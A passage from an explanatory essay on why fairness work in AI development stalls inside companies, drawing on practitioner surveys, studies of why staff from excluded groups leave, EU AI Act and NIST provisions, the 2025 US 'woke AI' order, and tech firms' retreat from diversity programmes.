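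Most companies in the study did not count fairness work in annual reviews, so it fell to a few motivated people who did it on top of their jobs. Colleagues often underestimated the work. When a designer arranged another workshop on fairness, a data scientist asked if they hadn't found the answer at the last one. The engineer who wrote the course was frustrated that others avoided responsibility, but as a woman of colour she felt uncomfortable lecturing them about it. A company that hires people like her to improve its products may only be giving them extra work without pay.

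### What companies do after agreeing that fairness matters

From October to December 2024, Malik, Bano and Zowghi asked 61 people who build, manage or govern AI what they believed and what their organisations did (*Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, 2025).

| Belief or practice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Diverse data reduce bias | 87% |
| Diverse and inclusive teams reduce bias | 67% |
| Their organisation considers diversity and inclusion during planning and development | 59% |
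| Their organisation considers them after development | 41% |
| Their organisation audits its datasets for bias | 41% |
| Their organisation has fully implemented policies on diversity and inclusion in AI | 18% |

Malik and colleagues see a disconnect between belief and practice. This is plausible, but most respondents were developers, who may not decide what their organisation does. Just over half had five years' experience or less, and some did not know about their organisation's policies. The sample is also so small that, even if the researchers had chosen respondents at random, the true share whose organisations audit their data could be from about 29% to 53%.

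Many organisations seem unsure what to do. Asked about governance, 54% of respondents named a lack of clear guidelines as an obstacle, and only 13% named resistance from stakeholders. Widder and colleagues found angry clients and managers, which seems to conflict with these figures, but they had asked specifically about ethical concerns, which tend to involve disagreements. A company may have no objection to fairness in general and still refuse a particular repair that costs money. *Advancing NLP Data Equity* (Cunningham, Shao and colleagues, 2025) also found persistent tension between commercial goals and commitments to equity among people in the United States who work with language data.

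Protecting privacy creates another obstacle. Removing personal details was the most common way of handling data for diversity and inclusion, mentioned by 62% of respondents. But 49% said a lack of complete and accurate demographic data made it hard to find diverse datasets. A bank that deletes applicants' race cannot compare refusal rates by race, so an employee who suspects a problem has no way to check. The bank could instead keep this information in a separate file that only its auditors can use.

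Attention to fairness also seems to fade once a product is finished, even though many faults appear only when people start using it. Amsterdam's corrected fraud model, for instance, seemed fair on old applications but became biased in a new direction on live ones.

### Why people from excluded groups leave

A diverse team can become less diverse if the people it hired leave. In *After the Offer*, Brown (2022) interviewed more than 40 people for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups. Some worked on AI teams and belonged to groups that have faced exclusion because of traits such as race, gender or disability. Others managed AI teams or worked on diversity at technology companies.

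Brown found three main reasons for leaving:

- **A hostile workplace.** Participants described colleagues who took credit for their work and teams whose members tried to get ahead by undermining each other.
- **Prejudice.** One woman said that she and a female colleague had to bring their manager to three meetings before he accepted that a business partner was sexist.
- **Few chances to develop.** People left when employers offered no path to promotion or did not value the kind of work they wanted to do.

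The last reason is closely connected to fairness. Many participants had gone into AI hoping to do social good, often by combining technical work with other disciplines. One left partly because the organisation was no longer interdisciplinary and people there insisted on a single role. Others said colleagues dismissed work on diversity as lacking rigour. A company that hires people because they might notice neglected problems, then treats those problems as a distraction, gives them a reason to leave.

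Managers made a large difference. Participants praised those who made sure people received credit and could finish speaking in meetings. Some of these managers belonged to excluded groups. Others had taken the time to learn about those groups, so here too people could acquire the relevant knowledge. But even good managers struggled when senior leaders did not support them.

Brown does not claim that the participants represent all such workers. The study had no comparison group of white men, who also leave hostile teams, and it did not measure how many people left or whether products became less fair afterwards. DeepMind, an AI company, paid for the fellowship that supported the study. A larger survey that Brown cites also suggests that treatment at work matters. In the Kapor Center's 2017 study of people who had left technology jobs in the United States, 37% gave unfairness as their main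 reason for leaving.

### Regulators need technical knowledge

An employee who fails to persuade a manager might turn to an outside body. Many European countries have equality bodies, public organisations that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. They know the law, but Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that they also need computer scientists, who can recognise some risks better than lawyers can.

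People who see a fairness problem do not always need a specialist in AI. In the 1980s, a British medical school built a program that learned from the school's past choices how to sort applications. The program copied the school's bias against women and people from immigrant backgrounds. An investigator could look for this kind of bias by comparing applications with results, though she would need to know which records to ask for and how to rule out other explanations.

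Zuiderveen Borgesius would like equality bodies to get involved before a government buys an AI system, when it is easier to demand access for audits. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets bodies that protect fundamental rights ask for documents about systems already in use, if the Act classes those systems as high-risk. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask another authority to arrange technical tests. Someone at the equality body has to understand the documents well enough to judge whether a test is needed.

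The same study also recommends hiring a more diverse workforce and teaching managers, lawyers and computer scientists about discrimination. It notes that computer scientists left to make value judgements alone often struggle to explain the risks to senior staff. Hiring computer scientists who are better at spotting risks would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is in explaining those risks to the people who can act on them.

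### What NIST and the EU ask of teams

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The January 2023 version says that a diverse team should inform decisions about risk throughout a system's life. Diversity here includes demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds, so the framework supports both diverse hiring and expertise without ranking them. It also says that senior executives should take responsibility for decisions about risk, which may matter more than the team's diversity to an engineer whose manager has rejected a fix.

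In July 2025, the Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Supporters think a technical guide should not promote contested ideas about hiring. Critics reply that the guide is voluntary and that organisations may miss risks if nothing prompts them to consult a wider range of people. The evidence on programmers doesn't settle this dispute.

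The EU's AI Act also makes team diversity voluntary. It encourages codes of conduct that promote inclusive and diverse development teams and stakeholder participation, but it sets no quotas. Supporters can argue that this leaves companies free to choose the people a product needs, while critics can argue that a company under pressure to launch will ignore a voluntary code.

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required providers and users of AI to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy", taking into account the people on whom a system would be used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that it and national governments should instead encourage companies to do this, to reduce the burden on companies, especially smaller ones. Critics feared that many would stop training their staff. Even compulsory training might achieve little, because a company could teach employees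 how a system works without explaining how it might discriminate.

Another provision addresses power more directly. When the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, who must be able to disregard a system's output or stop it. The engineer in the insurance case had the competence but not the authority. But this duty concerns the use of a finished system, so it would not give a developer a veto over its design.

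Some practitioners would welcome stronger rules. For *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who work on AI. Many said their organisations did little to enforce ethical standards. Several wanted common standards like those in the EU's AI Act, because they had to justify time spent on fairness to colleagues concerned with deadlines and budgets. A legal duty would help them justify that time even to an unsympathetic manager.

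### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Under the order, federal agencies should buy only large language models that are truthful, including about history and science, and ideologically neutral, which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into the models' answers. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

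Supporters argue that taxpayers should not pay for AI that puts ideology ahead of accuracy. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them. This is a fair criticism of a crude fix, because developers who want a model to show women as doctors more often may end up with one that misrepresents the past.

Critics answer that officials will have to decide which statements are neutral, and that companies may avoid legitimate work on bias to protect their contracts. An employee of a company that sells to the government may now find it harder to persuade her employer to fix a problem if she describes it as systemic racism, a concept criticized in the order. She might do better to report that a product makes more errors for one group, because that is also a claim about accuracy.

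The order covers only language models that the federal government buys, so it would not apply to a hospital's model for predicting costs. It also sets no rules about who may work on a development team.

### After companies cut their diversity programmes

Large technology companies began to withdraw from diversity programmes at about the same time. In January 2025 Meta told staff that it would close its diversity team and stop requiring a diverse range of candidates for vacancies, citing changes in law and policy. Google dropped its targets for hiring from underrepresented groups the next month, shortly after President Trump ordered agencies to make federal contractors certify that they ran no diversity programmes that broke anti-discrimination law.

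Supporters of these changes say targets push managers to choose people by race or sex, which is unfair to other applicants and may be illegal. Opponents say the programmes widened the search for candidates and helped correct existing bias, and that companies are abandoning lawful measures out of fear.

Some of these programmes were already losing staff. UNLEASH (2024), a human resources publication, reported an analysis of 10,000 large companies by the data firm Revelio Labs. Staff in diversity roles were leaving much faster than companies were cutting the jobs, partly because they felt unable to make the difference they had hoped for.

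It is unclear how the retreat has affected work on fair algorithms, because Brown, Widder and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Malik and colleagues all collected their evidence before 2025. Their findings suggest different possible effects. Brown's participants relied on employee groups for advice and support, including when they wanted to bring questions about diversity into their work on AI, so they might find it harder to continue without these groups. But Brown also says that diversity staff and AI teams often worked separately, with little contact. Where they did, closing the diversity office may have changed the algorithms very little, and fairness questions on a compulsory launch form could remain after the office closed.
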